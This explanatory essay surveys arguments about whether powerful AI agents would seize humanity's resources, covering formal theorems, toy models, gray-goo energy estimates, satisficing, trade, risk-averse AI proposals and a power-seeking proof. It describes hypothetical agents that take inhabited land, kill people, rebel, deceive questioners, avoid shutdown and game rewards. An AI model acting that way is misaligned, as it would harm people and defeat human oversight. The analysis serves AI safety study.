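1. Matter and energy help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
2. The places where people live contain matter and energy that the agent could use.
3. The agent gives little or no weight to what happens in those places.
4. The agent can take them at a cost smaller than what it gains.
5. If people lose those places, the result is an existential catastrophe.

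If all five conditions are true of an agent, it will cause an existential catastrophe, even if having the places where people live would make it only slightly better off.

Even a very powerful agent might not meet all five conditions. Whether it gives people any weight depends on how its goals came about, and whether it can easily take their land depends on who can resist. The loss might also not be existential in Bostrom's sense. If an agent took one continent and then stopped, it might kill a billion people, but the survivors could perhaps recover.

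Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an observer could expect an agent much smarter than people to acquire more matter, even without knowing how it would do so. They are answering critics who doubt that anyone can predict what such an agent would do, and they compare the situation to chess. Someone who plays against a far stronger program can't predict its next move, but can be very confident that the program will win.

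### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the argument precise with a mathematical model. They divide the universe into n separate regions. The agent has a stock of resources, such as energy, materials or technology. At each step it divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Its action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones.

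The agent cares only about how the universe ends up. If region i ends in state sᵢ, the total value to the agent is

$$U(s)=U_1(s_1)+U_2(s_2)+\dots+U_n(s_n).$$

In the model, the agent always follows a plan with the highest total value that its resources allow. If several plans tie, it may follow any of them.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same value to it. If an agent is indifferent to the region where people live, it values cities, forests and bare rock there equally. But it may still want resources from that region to use elsewhere.

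Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action in a region "non-null" if it produces resources that the agent did not put in. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that includes at least one non-null action and, at every step, gives back everything the agent put in, such as drilling for oil with a drill that never wears out. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to start is a "free lunch". A cheap lunch is "compatible" with the agent's plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle.

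They also give solar panels as an example, since the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. But panels don't fit the formal definition, which doesn't allow a loss at any step. The agent has less energy than before until the panels have replaced what it used. The theorems would need a small extension to cover investments like this, which are probably the most common way to gather resources.

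### What the three theorems prove

If an agent is indifferent to H and could add a compatible cheap lunch in H to one of its best plans, then by Theorem 1 at least one of its best plans extracts resources from H. The proof adds the cheap lunch to a best plan that leaves H alone. The agent's actions elsewhere can stay the same, because the lunch borrows only idle resources and returns them. The agent doesn't care how H ends up, so the new plan has the same total value and is also one of the best.

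This result is weak because the plan that leaves H alone is also one of the best. The agent might choose between them at random, and even a slight preference for leaving places untouched would save H. But Theorem 1 does show that indifference alone doesn't guarantee safety. To be sure that the agent would leave H alone, someone would at least have to check that no plan for H is a cheap lunch compatible with any best plan. If H offers a free lunch, at least one best plan extracts resources from H, no matter what the agent values elsewhere.

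Theorem 2 is stronger and says that *every* best plan extracts from H. Let u be the highest value the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from H. The theorem has these conditions:

- The agent is indifferent to H.
- With extra resources, it could follow a plan B for the other regions that is worth more than u.
- A cheap lunch in H, compatible with B, supplies those extra resources in time for B to use them.

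Any plan that extracts nothing from H gets at most u from the other regions. Plan B and the cheap lunch together get more than u, and H is worth the same to the agent either way, so a plan that extracts nothing from H cannot be optimal. Unlike in Theorem 1, the agent now has a use for the resources. That use can be minor, because the proof works even if B is worth only a billionth more than u.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about H to some extent. Let Δ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of H. If the other conditions hold and

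$$U(B)>u+\Delta,$$

then every best plan still extracts from H. The agent can lose at most Δ in H, and it gains more than that elsewhere.

None of the three theorems specifies how much the agent takes. Taking a single barrel of oil would count as extraction, and that need not kill anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it shows exactly which conditions separate an agent that might take something from one that certainly will.

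### The bit universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world, the bit universe, to show how an agent could take everything. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for something disordered and useless. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible at the end, though it may weight 1s more heavily in some regions than in others.

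Suppose region G holds 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. Region H holds 1010, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves H alone, it has to get all its energy from G. It burns one 0 and uses the energy to turn another 0 into a 1. It then does the same with the remaining two bits. G ends as 11XX, which is worth 2.

If the agent burns H instead, it gets four units of energy and can turn all four bits of G into 1s. G ends as 1111, which is worth 4, and H ends as XXXX. Only plans that burn all of H can achieve this, because setting four bits of G to 1 takes four units of energy, and the agent can't get any of that energy from G without losing a bit that it wants to turn into a 1. The conditions of Theorem 2 hold, since u is 2 and plan B is worth 4. The agent leaves nothing in H, which goes beyond the theorem's conclusion.

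The agent burns all of H only because G has enough 0s to change to 1s. If G had started as 1100, the agent would have needed just two units of energy, and burning the other two bits of H would have gained it nothing. Similarly, in the general result, every best plan burns all of H or all but one bit if there are at least as many 0s outside H as bits in H.

People in H may not be safe even if the agent also cares about H. The table shows what the agent does if it also places some value on each 1 in H.

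| Value of each 1 in H | H at the end | G at the end | Total value | Total value if the agent left H alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 | 6 |

Suppose the people in H can live only if H keeps the pattern 1010. They die in all four cases. When a 1 in H is worth 0.25, the agent values the 1s there but values the energy more, so it burns them. At 0.75 it keeps the 1s and burns the 0s. At 2 it burns nothing in H, but it brings in energy from G and fills H with 1s, which also destroys the pattern.

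Theorem 3 covers only the first two rows. Its condition holds only if the value of a 1 in H is below 0.5, because Δ here is four times that value. Above 0.5, the agent might not extract anything from H, but it still rearranges H to suit itself.

If the agent valued the pattern 1010 itself at more than 2 and every other arrangement of H at nothing, it would leave H alone, because burning H would gain it only 2 in G. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an agent is unlikely to value what people value unless someone designs it to, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Much of the danger depends on this claim about where an agent's goals come from, which the model doesn't prove.

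### How much energy life contains

On the real Earth, an agent has a reason to take inhabited land only if it would gain more resources than it used. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would, based on figures from Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). A square meter of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight on a clear day, and the living things on it contain about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

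Life on a typical square meter contains only as much energy as that area receives from ten days of sunlight. An agent that needed energy quickly might burn a forest for fuel, but one that planned to stay for a million years would care much more about the sunlight and would clear the forest to make room to collect it.

Freitas, a nanotechnology expert, wanted to know how quickly tiny self-replicating machines could consume all life on Earth. He called this global ecophagy, better known as the "gray goo" problem. The machines would not have to be agents. But he thought they would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident, so they would probably exist only if someone worked for a long time to create them.

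Such machines would have more reason to consume living things than rock, because living matter is unusual in providing both fuel and carbon, their main building material. Carbon makes up about 23 percent of living matter but only 0.03 percent of the Earth's crust. Rock also contains very little usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic meter, while the designs Freitas considered need at least 100,000 watts.

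### What limits the speed

If nothing slowed the machines down, their total mass would grow as

$$M(t)=M_0\,e^{t/\tau},$$

where M₀ is the mass at the start and τ is the time that a machine needs to replicate. Freitas starts with one machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Life on Earth has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contains enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. To reach that mass, the population has to grow for about 76 times τ. Freitas considers 100 seconds a reasonable value for τ, which gives a total of 7,600 seconds, or about two hours.

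In practice it would take much longer. If the machines drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to spread around the world, though an agent could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 places. They might also run short of some elements, such as sulfur, which is so scarce in living things and rock that waiting for it could slow replication by a factor of up to 41.

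Freitas found that waste heat would be a tighter limit. He expects the machines to release about 100 million joules for each kilogram they process. If the process releases a total energy E and the Earth's surface must not get hotter than a temperature T, the machines need at least

$$t=\frac{E}{4\pi R^2\epsilon\sigma T^4-P},$$

where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates heat, σ is the same physical constant as in the calculation for large computers, and P is the power of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The bottom of the fraction is the extra heat that the Earth can radiate into space when it is at temperature T.

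Freitas estimates that the machines would use 5 × 10²³ joules to convert all living matter, at 100 million joules per kilogram. An Earth 4 °C warmer can radiate away about 10¹⁶ extra watts, so the conversion would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. It would take about four months if the Earth warmed by 19 °C, and only 12 days if it reached the boiling point of water, but at that temperature the machines would start to cook the living matter they feed on.

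The 20 months may be an overestimate. Freitas's figure of 100 million joules is for making one kilogram of finished machine. The finished machines would have at most 23 percent of the mass of living things. If only that mass counts, the time at 4 °C of warming falls to about five months.

Freitas is hopeful because fast replicators would produce a lot of heat, so people could notice them early and destroy them. Living things might also survive very slow replicators. He estimates that plants and other organisms could regrow if the machines consumed less than a certain share of them each year, which he puts between 0.4 and 10 percent. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats his view that effective countermeasures should be feasible, but adds that they will take significant effort to develop and deploy.

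The chance of detecting the heat from expansion is much more reassuring about an accident or a small group of terrorists than about an agent that has already defeated everyone who might stop it, since such an agent would have no reason to hide. The heat would also be dangerous in itself. Machinery on the Earth's surface that released 10¹⁶ watts from stored fuel or nuclear fusion, roughly 500 times as much power as people use today, would warm the planet by about 4 °C even if it never touched a living thing. An agent could avoid this warming by moving its industry into space, but it might do so only if it needed a cooler Earth.

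### The archive agent on inhabited land

The archive agent meets the indifference condition exactly, because it doesn't care what happens to the places where people live as long as the archive survives. Suppose it can build enough vaults underground and in asteroids to give the archive a 99.9999 percent chance of surviving for some long period. With sunlight and matter from inhabited land, it could raise this chance by one in a billion. If the agent gives up nothing to take these extra resources, Theorem 2 applies, and every best plan includes taking them, even if billions of people die as a result, because the agent gives their lives no weight.

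Many sensible steps for protecting an archive would kill people. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, so the agent might remove them from the atmosphere. It might cover farmland with solar collectors to power its machines, or clear the cities around its vaults so that nobody could approach unseen.

If the agent cared about people a little, that would protect them from some of these steps but not all. Suppose it valued their survival as much as an extra one-in-a-million chance of keeping the archive. It would not kill them to raise that chance by one in a billion. But if it thought people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the archive, and killing them would remove that danger, it would still kill them. It would not have this reason to kill people who clearly could not attack the vaults, but it might still want their land.

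The theorems don't apply while the agent depends on people for supplies or expects them to fight back, because taking their land is then not a "cheap lunch". Even a self-sufficient agent that people couldn't resist might prefer to trade with them, leave the Earth alone or stop when it had enough, depending on its goals and the resources each option would use.

### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model is a perfect optimizer that knows every plan open to it and the exact result of each, which no real agent could know. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent that approximates this would probably still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. But they accept that the model can't show when a limited agent would begin to behave this way. Critics of similar theorems also question whether real AI systems would resemble optimizing agents at all.

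Because the model assumes perfect foresight, it also leaves out the danger that gathering matter will provoke an attack. Extra resources can never make the agent worse off, because it can always leave them unused. The model can include rivals only as parts of a region whose reactions the agent predicts correctly, so it can't represent two agents each trying to guess what the other will do.

The model's regions are also more separate than real places. An action in one region affects another only through the resources that the agent moves between them, and the agent values each region independently, then adds up the values. On Earth, air, water and heat move between regions. This can make the real danger greater than in the model, since an agent that never entered the region where people lived could still poison their rivers or overheat their climate. It can also protect people, because an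 agent that needed clean air or a stable climate for its own machines would have to preserve them for everyone nearby.

Finally, the agent exists outside the model's universe. It isn't made of matter from any region, and no event in a region can destroy it unless the model includes a special rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest one under which the agent loses all useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they consider this ad hoc. Their theorems therefore support Omohundro's claim about resources better than his claim about self-protection. The archive agent wants resources only to protect itself, so its case needs a separate calculation of how much safer each extra ton of matter would make it.

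## Whether the agent would stop short of taking everything

An agent that could take everything might still have a reason to leave some of it alone. Its goal might need very little matter, or it might accept a result that is good enough. It might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, or prefer a safe share of the world to the risk of fighting for all of it. Each of these limits depends on the agent having something to lose by going further.

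### Goals that need very little matter

An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips needs only a few meters of wire. Bostrom argues in a footnote that it might still pursue resources without limit, provided that acquiring them has no relevant downside for the agent. After making the paperclips, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then keep repeating the checks in case earlier ones were mistaken. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

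A small calculation shows how much depends on this condition. Let success be worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and suppose the chance of an undetected error is one in a million. A check that cuts this to one in ten million is worth

$$10^{-6}-10^{-7}=0.0000009$$

of the goal's full value. All later checks together can add at most another 0.0000001. Any larger cost or competing value therefore stops the agent. If the extra machinery had a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing an accident that melted the paperclips, the agent would do better to leave them on the table.

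However, this agent gives no weight to harm to people. If it has idle machines, fears no accident or attack and wants nothing else, even a gain of 0.0000009 is enough reason to continue. A designer who wants it to stop should therefore give it a penalty for continuing as well as a small goal. For example, if each ton of matter it used took away a billionth of the goal's value, the agent would use at most 900 tons on the check. It might still find ways of using matter that the penalty didn't count.

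Discounting the future does not by itself give the agent a reason to stop because, as in Bostrom's argument about probes, it reduces the value of both the resources a later launch would use and the benefits it would bring. It can still matter when those benefits would take a very long time to arrive. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a 2.5-million-year journey to the Andromeda galaxy divides the value of whatever is there by about 10¹⁰⁹⁰⁰. Discounting might therefore keep an agent in its own galaxy, but it would not protect the planet where the agent starts.

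### Agents that accept a good enough outcome

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested agents that "satisfice", meaning that they carry out any plan whose expected value passes a set threshold instead of looking for the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe this as perhaps the first proposal for limiting how hard an agent optimizes.

Suppose the archive agent satisfices, accepting any plan that gives the archive at least a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 centuries. Six independent vaults would pass if each had a 10 percent risk of failing per century. A plan to turn the Earth's crust into vaults would also pass, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan over the other. If the agent carries out the first acceptable plan it finds, people's safety depends on the order in which it considers plans.

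An agent that only needs to pass a threshold could also do so by building a second agent that maximizes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a surefire way to satisfice. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He writes that a very lazy person who could build hardworking genies might find that building them is the laziest option, and that a lazy AI might similarly build an ambitious successor or rewrite its own code.

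How likely the agent is to stop short depends on how hard its threshold is to reach. An agent that needs six vaults can just build them. If it needs a cure for every disease, most of the simple plans will fail, and building a powerful maximizer may be one of the few plans left.

One response is to penalize overshooting. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given target. An agent told to aim for 32 paperclips would count a plan that yields a billion as a failure. But many plans can hit the same target, and some may harm people, so the agent still needs another rule for choosing among them.

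Yudkowsky also argues that an agent content with few resources would not protect people from the next agent. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

### Trade and plenty elsewhere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that Hall (2007) and Waser (2008) expected powerful AI systems to treat people well because the systems would profit from cooperation. This expectation rests on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything.

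The MIRI essay gives an example with two imaginary countries.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours instead. Freedonia saves an hour even though it was already better at making both.

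Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading. It does not compare trading with taking. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farmland at little cost and save two hours by using it, conquest would pay better than trade. Yudkowsky's own examples are horses, which people could still send to the glue factory after cars arrived, and Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. An agent that cares only about resources will leave people theirs when

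$$T>V-C,$$

where T is what the agent gains by trading with them, V is what it could gain by using their resources itself, and C is what it would cost to take them.

As the agent grows stronger, its better technology is likely to raise V and its greater power is likely to lower C. T may fall too, since people can sell the agent only what it can't get more easily elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation would be the best policy for a machine not much more powerful than all of humanity together. They expect a much stronger machine to trade only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

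The physicist Frank Tipler (2015) suggested that powerful agents would ignore people because resources are abundant in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that asteroids and open sunlight may well be easier to use than the Earth, but an agent can take all of them. Tipler would have to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth. Abundance could still delay the harm. An agent with a limited number of machines would send them to the best sites first, and might reach inhabited land late.

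### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The Earth intercepts only a tiny part of the Sun's light. If R is the radius of the Earth and d its distance from the Sun, the share is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}\approx4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap that let the Earth's light through, and it would lose only that share of its power.

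Yudkowsky argues that an agent with no concern for people would not leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would pay only if he wanted to. People also could not count on receiving the agent's generosity by chance. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

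The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt are among those who draw the opposite conclusion from how little an agent would give up by sparing people. They argue that very slight concern for humans, or a modest bargain with them, would be enough for the agent to spare them. If the Sun's whole output is worth 1 to an agent, and that value rises in proportion to the energy it gets, the agent will leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth as long as it values the survival of life there at more than 0.00000000045.

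The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky's claim applies only to agents that don't care about people at all. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted the claim in that conditional form. Yudkowsky grants that an agent that wanted to keep people alive could do so with few resources. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The disagreement is over whether an AI would end up with any concern for people. An AI that learns from human writing might well acquire some preferences about humans, which makes them a more likely object of its concern than a cause picked at random from billions, but those preferences need not be kind.

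Keeping the Earth habitable could lose the agent time as well as sunlight, because the agent starts on the Earth and may have to build its first factories more slowly. Delay matters to an agent that wants as much of the universe as possible. The most distant galaxies that anything leaving today could ever reach are about 16 billion light-years away, and the expansion of the universe brings that limit about one light-year closer every year. A one-year delay loses the agent about 2 parts in 10 billion of the volume within reach. A ten-year delay loses about 2 parts in a billion, which is far more than the Earth's sunlight is worth to an agent with billions of galaxies, but still very little.

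*On Eating the Sun* points out that an agent might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. The Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years, and the physicist Seth Lloyd found that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. To spare the Earth after taking the Sun apart, the agent would have to replace the sunlight rather than just leave a gap. With perfectly efficient lamps powered by fusion reactors, this would take about 9 million tons of hydrogen a year, or about 4 trillionths of the Sun's mass over a billion years. The agent would give up even less than it would by leaving the gap, but a mild preference for leaving things undisturbed would not be enough to make it replace the sunlight.

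If the agent spared people, its largest expected loss might come from the danger they pose. If people left free on the Earth had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that destroyed the agent, this expected loss would be about 2,000 times what it would lose by leaving them the sunlight. It could reduce the danger by watching people closely or by limiting what they could build. An agent with only slight concern for people might also move everyone into one small habitat and use the rest of the planet, much as weak concern for a region fails to protect it in Theorem 3. People would avoid extinction, but they might permanently lose nearly all of their potential, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

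People could also bargain if they had some way to resist. Suppose a fight gave them a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, while a truce carried no risk for it. Letting people keep the Earth's sunlight in exchange for peace would then be an excellent deal for the agent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* warns that intelligent agents may fight even when all of them would prefer another outcome, for example because each side doubts that the other will keep its promises. It adds that a conflict can be terrible for people while the AI loses little.

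### A safe share or a gamble for everything

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI would be less likely to succeed and have less reason to try. Whether it tried would depend on how much it expected to get from cooperation, compared with what it would get from winning or losing a conflict.

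In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon presented joint work on this idea, most of which she credited to Carl Shulman. She imagines an AI that wants copies of a certain genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers getting that trillionth for certain to a 10 percent chance of getting everything. If it could use the whole universe, the gamble would be worth 100 billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

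An agent that prefers the safe share is risk-averse in resources, usually because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. Shulman claims in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that most goals, with a narrow class of exceptions, would make an agent risk-averse in this way. Such an agent would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought it was very likely to win a conflict.

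Salamon also considers an AI that could use far more copies than the universe has room for. Such an AI might care mostly about the tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly greater resources. It might still be fairly risk-averse, because having a million times more matter would not make it a million times more likely to discover such physics. She adds that deals are possible only if the AI is strong enough to threaten people but no surer that it would win than that they would keep their promises.

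### Building AI systems that are easily satisfied

Two proposals from 2026 would give AI systems preferences of this kind. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organization Forethought, proposes that companies train AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Companies would also pay the systems for their work. The report builds on earlier proposals, several of them from 2025, for making deals with AI systems whose goals might conflict with those of their developers.

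The report recommends that an AI's utility, meaning how much it values having w dollars, should approximate

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w},$$

where a larger α makes the AI more averse to risk. However much wealth it has, its utility never exceeds 1, so taking over the universe is worth just under 1. Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and q the chance that people really pay the x dollars they promised. If the AI gets nothing after a failed rebellion or a broken promise, it prefers to cooperate when

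$$q\,(1-e^{-\alpha x})>p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}.$$

In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01, p is 50 percent and q is 51 percent. An offer of about $394 would then outweigh an even chance of ruling the universe. For an AI that discounts future income by 10 percent a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the required offer rises to $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for very capable labor. An AI without diminishing returns would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

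Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of being paid $394.

No payment works if p is at least as large as q. Forethought accepts that a very powerful AI might be almost certain of success, and hopes that people can first make deals with weaker systems, which could then help make later ones safe. Under the formula, a payment can remove the AI's reason to rebel even though the AI still wants more. Once it is sure of keeping $2,000, it has only about two billionths of its maximum utility left to gain. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would then deter it, but it would still take over if doing so carried no risk.

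Diminishing returns would not by themselves stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished a task, although a reader suggested in a comment on Forethought's newsletter that they would. Bostrom's paperclip agent gets steeply diminishing returns from checking its work, but it continues because it loses nothing by checking.

The second proposal starts with preferences that AI systems may already have. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers find out what an AI wants and satisfy the preferences that take few resources, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. If an AI wants high scores from whatever grades its work, developers can easily provide them. The post compares this desire to hunger, which doesn't make a person bad but would lead almost anyone to steal if they had no other way to eat.

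Suppose cooperating would get an AI 99 percent of what it could hope for, and the AI is 95 percent sure its developers will keep their word. It would rebel only if it thought it had more than a 94 percent chance of success. According to the post, this would not hold back a vastly more powerful AI indefinitely. It could also backfire if the AI had ambitious goals as well, because those goals would then have more influence over what it did.

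Developers would also have to find out what an AI wants. The post's author tried this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one conversation and denied having any such preferences in another. Two conversations are weak evidence of what the model would do if the stakes were real.

An AI with many modest desires would still be insatiable if it also had one desire without limit. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that people want only so much oxygen but may keep wanting to improve the world, so their preferences as a whole have no limit either.

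That argument applies fully only when taking over carries almost no risk. Suppose 99.9 percent of an AI's possible satisfaction comes from desires that a safe share would completely meet, and 0.1 percent comes from controlling as much of the universe as it can. If it would lose everything in a failed rebellion, it will rebel only when its chance of success is above 99.9 percent. The desire for control therefore hardly affects what the AI does while it faces real opposition, but leads it to take everything once it faces none.

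Nobody has shown that training can produce such preferences reliably, especially in systems much more capable than today's. In an online discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether such training would work for superintelligent systems, but he thought the chance was high enough to be worth trying.

### How many vaults would content the archive agent

If the archive agent starts with three vaults and they fail independently, slow, logarithmic growth in their number already gives it about a 99.9 percent chance of surviving forever. Nothing else it does can raise that chance by more than about 0.1 percentage points, so if survival is all it cares about, it would not risk a war with a 1 percent chance of destroying it.

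But the agent's goal is to keep the archive intact "for as long as possible", and it might value every extra century equally or discount the future. With a 10 percent risk per vault per century, N independent vaults last 10^N centuries on average, so each new vault makes the archive last ten times as long. If the agent discounts the future by 1 percent per century, though, most of the value comes from the first few vaults.

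| Number of vaults | Average lifetime in centuries | Value with discounting, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.999999% |

Suppose the agent has six safe vaults and could start a fight that would leave it with either ten vaults or none. If it discounts the future, it fights only if it is more than 99.99 percent sure of winning. If it counts every century equally, it fights whenever its chance of winning is better than 1 in 10,000, because ten vaults last 10,000 times as long as six. The second kind of agent values each extra vault more than the last, so it seems to belong to Shulman's class of exceptions. A small payment would not keep it peaceful, even though its goal sounds modest.

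A hazard that all the vaults share changes both results. If people have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying every vault, the agent gains far more by removing that danger than by going from six vaults to ten. It could do this by defeating people or by moving a few copies to a star they cannot reach. Moving the copies might satisfy an agent that wanted to avoid a fight, but an agent certain of winning could do that and still take the Earth.

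The agent's designers could make it stop by combining discounting with a penalty for the matter it uses. Suppose each vault it keeps subtracts a millionth of the maximum value. An eighth vault would add about nine millionths, so the agent builds it. A ninth would add slightly less than a millionth, so the agent stops at eight.

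## Whether real agents would seek resources on this scale

The archive agent is an invented example, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems take its goals as given. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is likely to build such an agent, and experiments on current AI systems have only begun to provide evidence.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

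- **Usefulness.** Some things, such as resources, would improve an agent's chance of success for many goals and in many situations.
- **Pursuit.** Many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic pursuit.** Many intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom goes in a single sentence from claiming that certain things would be useful to many agents to claiming that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

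Concluding that agents would pursue resources on a catastrophic scale is an even larger step than concluding that they would pursue them at all. Most people work for wages, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people don't try partly because they would fail, but also because most of them don't find world domination appealing.

The archive agent has no other values to hold it back, so it is likely to pursue any resource it finds useful, even if that greatly harms others. The dispute is over whether real agents would resemble it or the philosopher who leaves the bank alone.

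### The argument from misaligned goals

A common informal argument for catastrophic pursuit is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with goals nobody intended, and that these agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned by the usual definitions but is no threat to anyone. The argument works only if the agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or want something else strongly enough to outweigh it.

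Training does produce unintended goals. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

He accepts that mistakes like these will continue, but says that none of the known cases is anywhere near the scale required for the argument, and that many involve very simple systems. A language model trained on most areas of human knowledge is much better at interpreting what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

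The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o knows what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories, because an agent that planned to deceive people would give the same answer. Thorstad himself lists deception among the reasons bad goals are hard to detect.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the informal argument with a theorem. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent is optimal, meaning it always takes the actions that bring the most reward.

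They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can get from state s when its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

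For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path shuts it down permanently. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay in whichever it chooses. Each of the four end states (off, room A, room B and room C) has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot gets 1/2 per step on average if it is off, so being off has a power of 1/2. From the corridor it can pick the best of the three rooms, which is worth 3/4 per step on average, so the corridor has a power of 3/4.

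If the robot maximizes its average reward over the long run, it will go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and only one of them is shutdown, so the robot avoids shutdown three times in four.

The argument holds for any four different rewards, not only for rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0 to the four end states. The 9 belongs to the "off" state in six of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of any of the three rooms makes staying on best.

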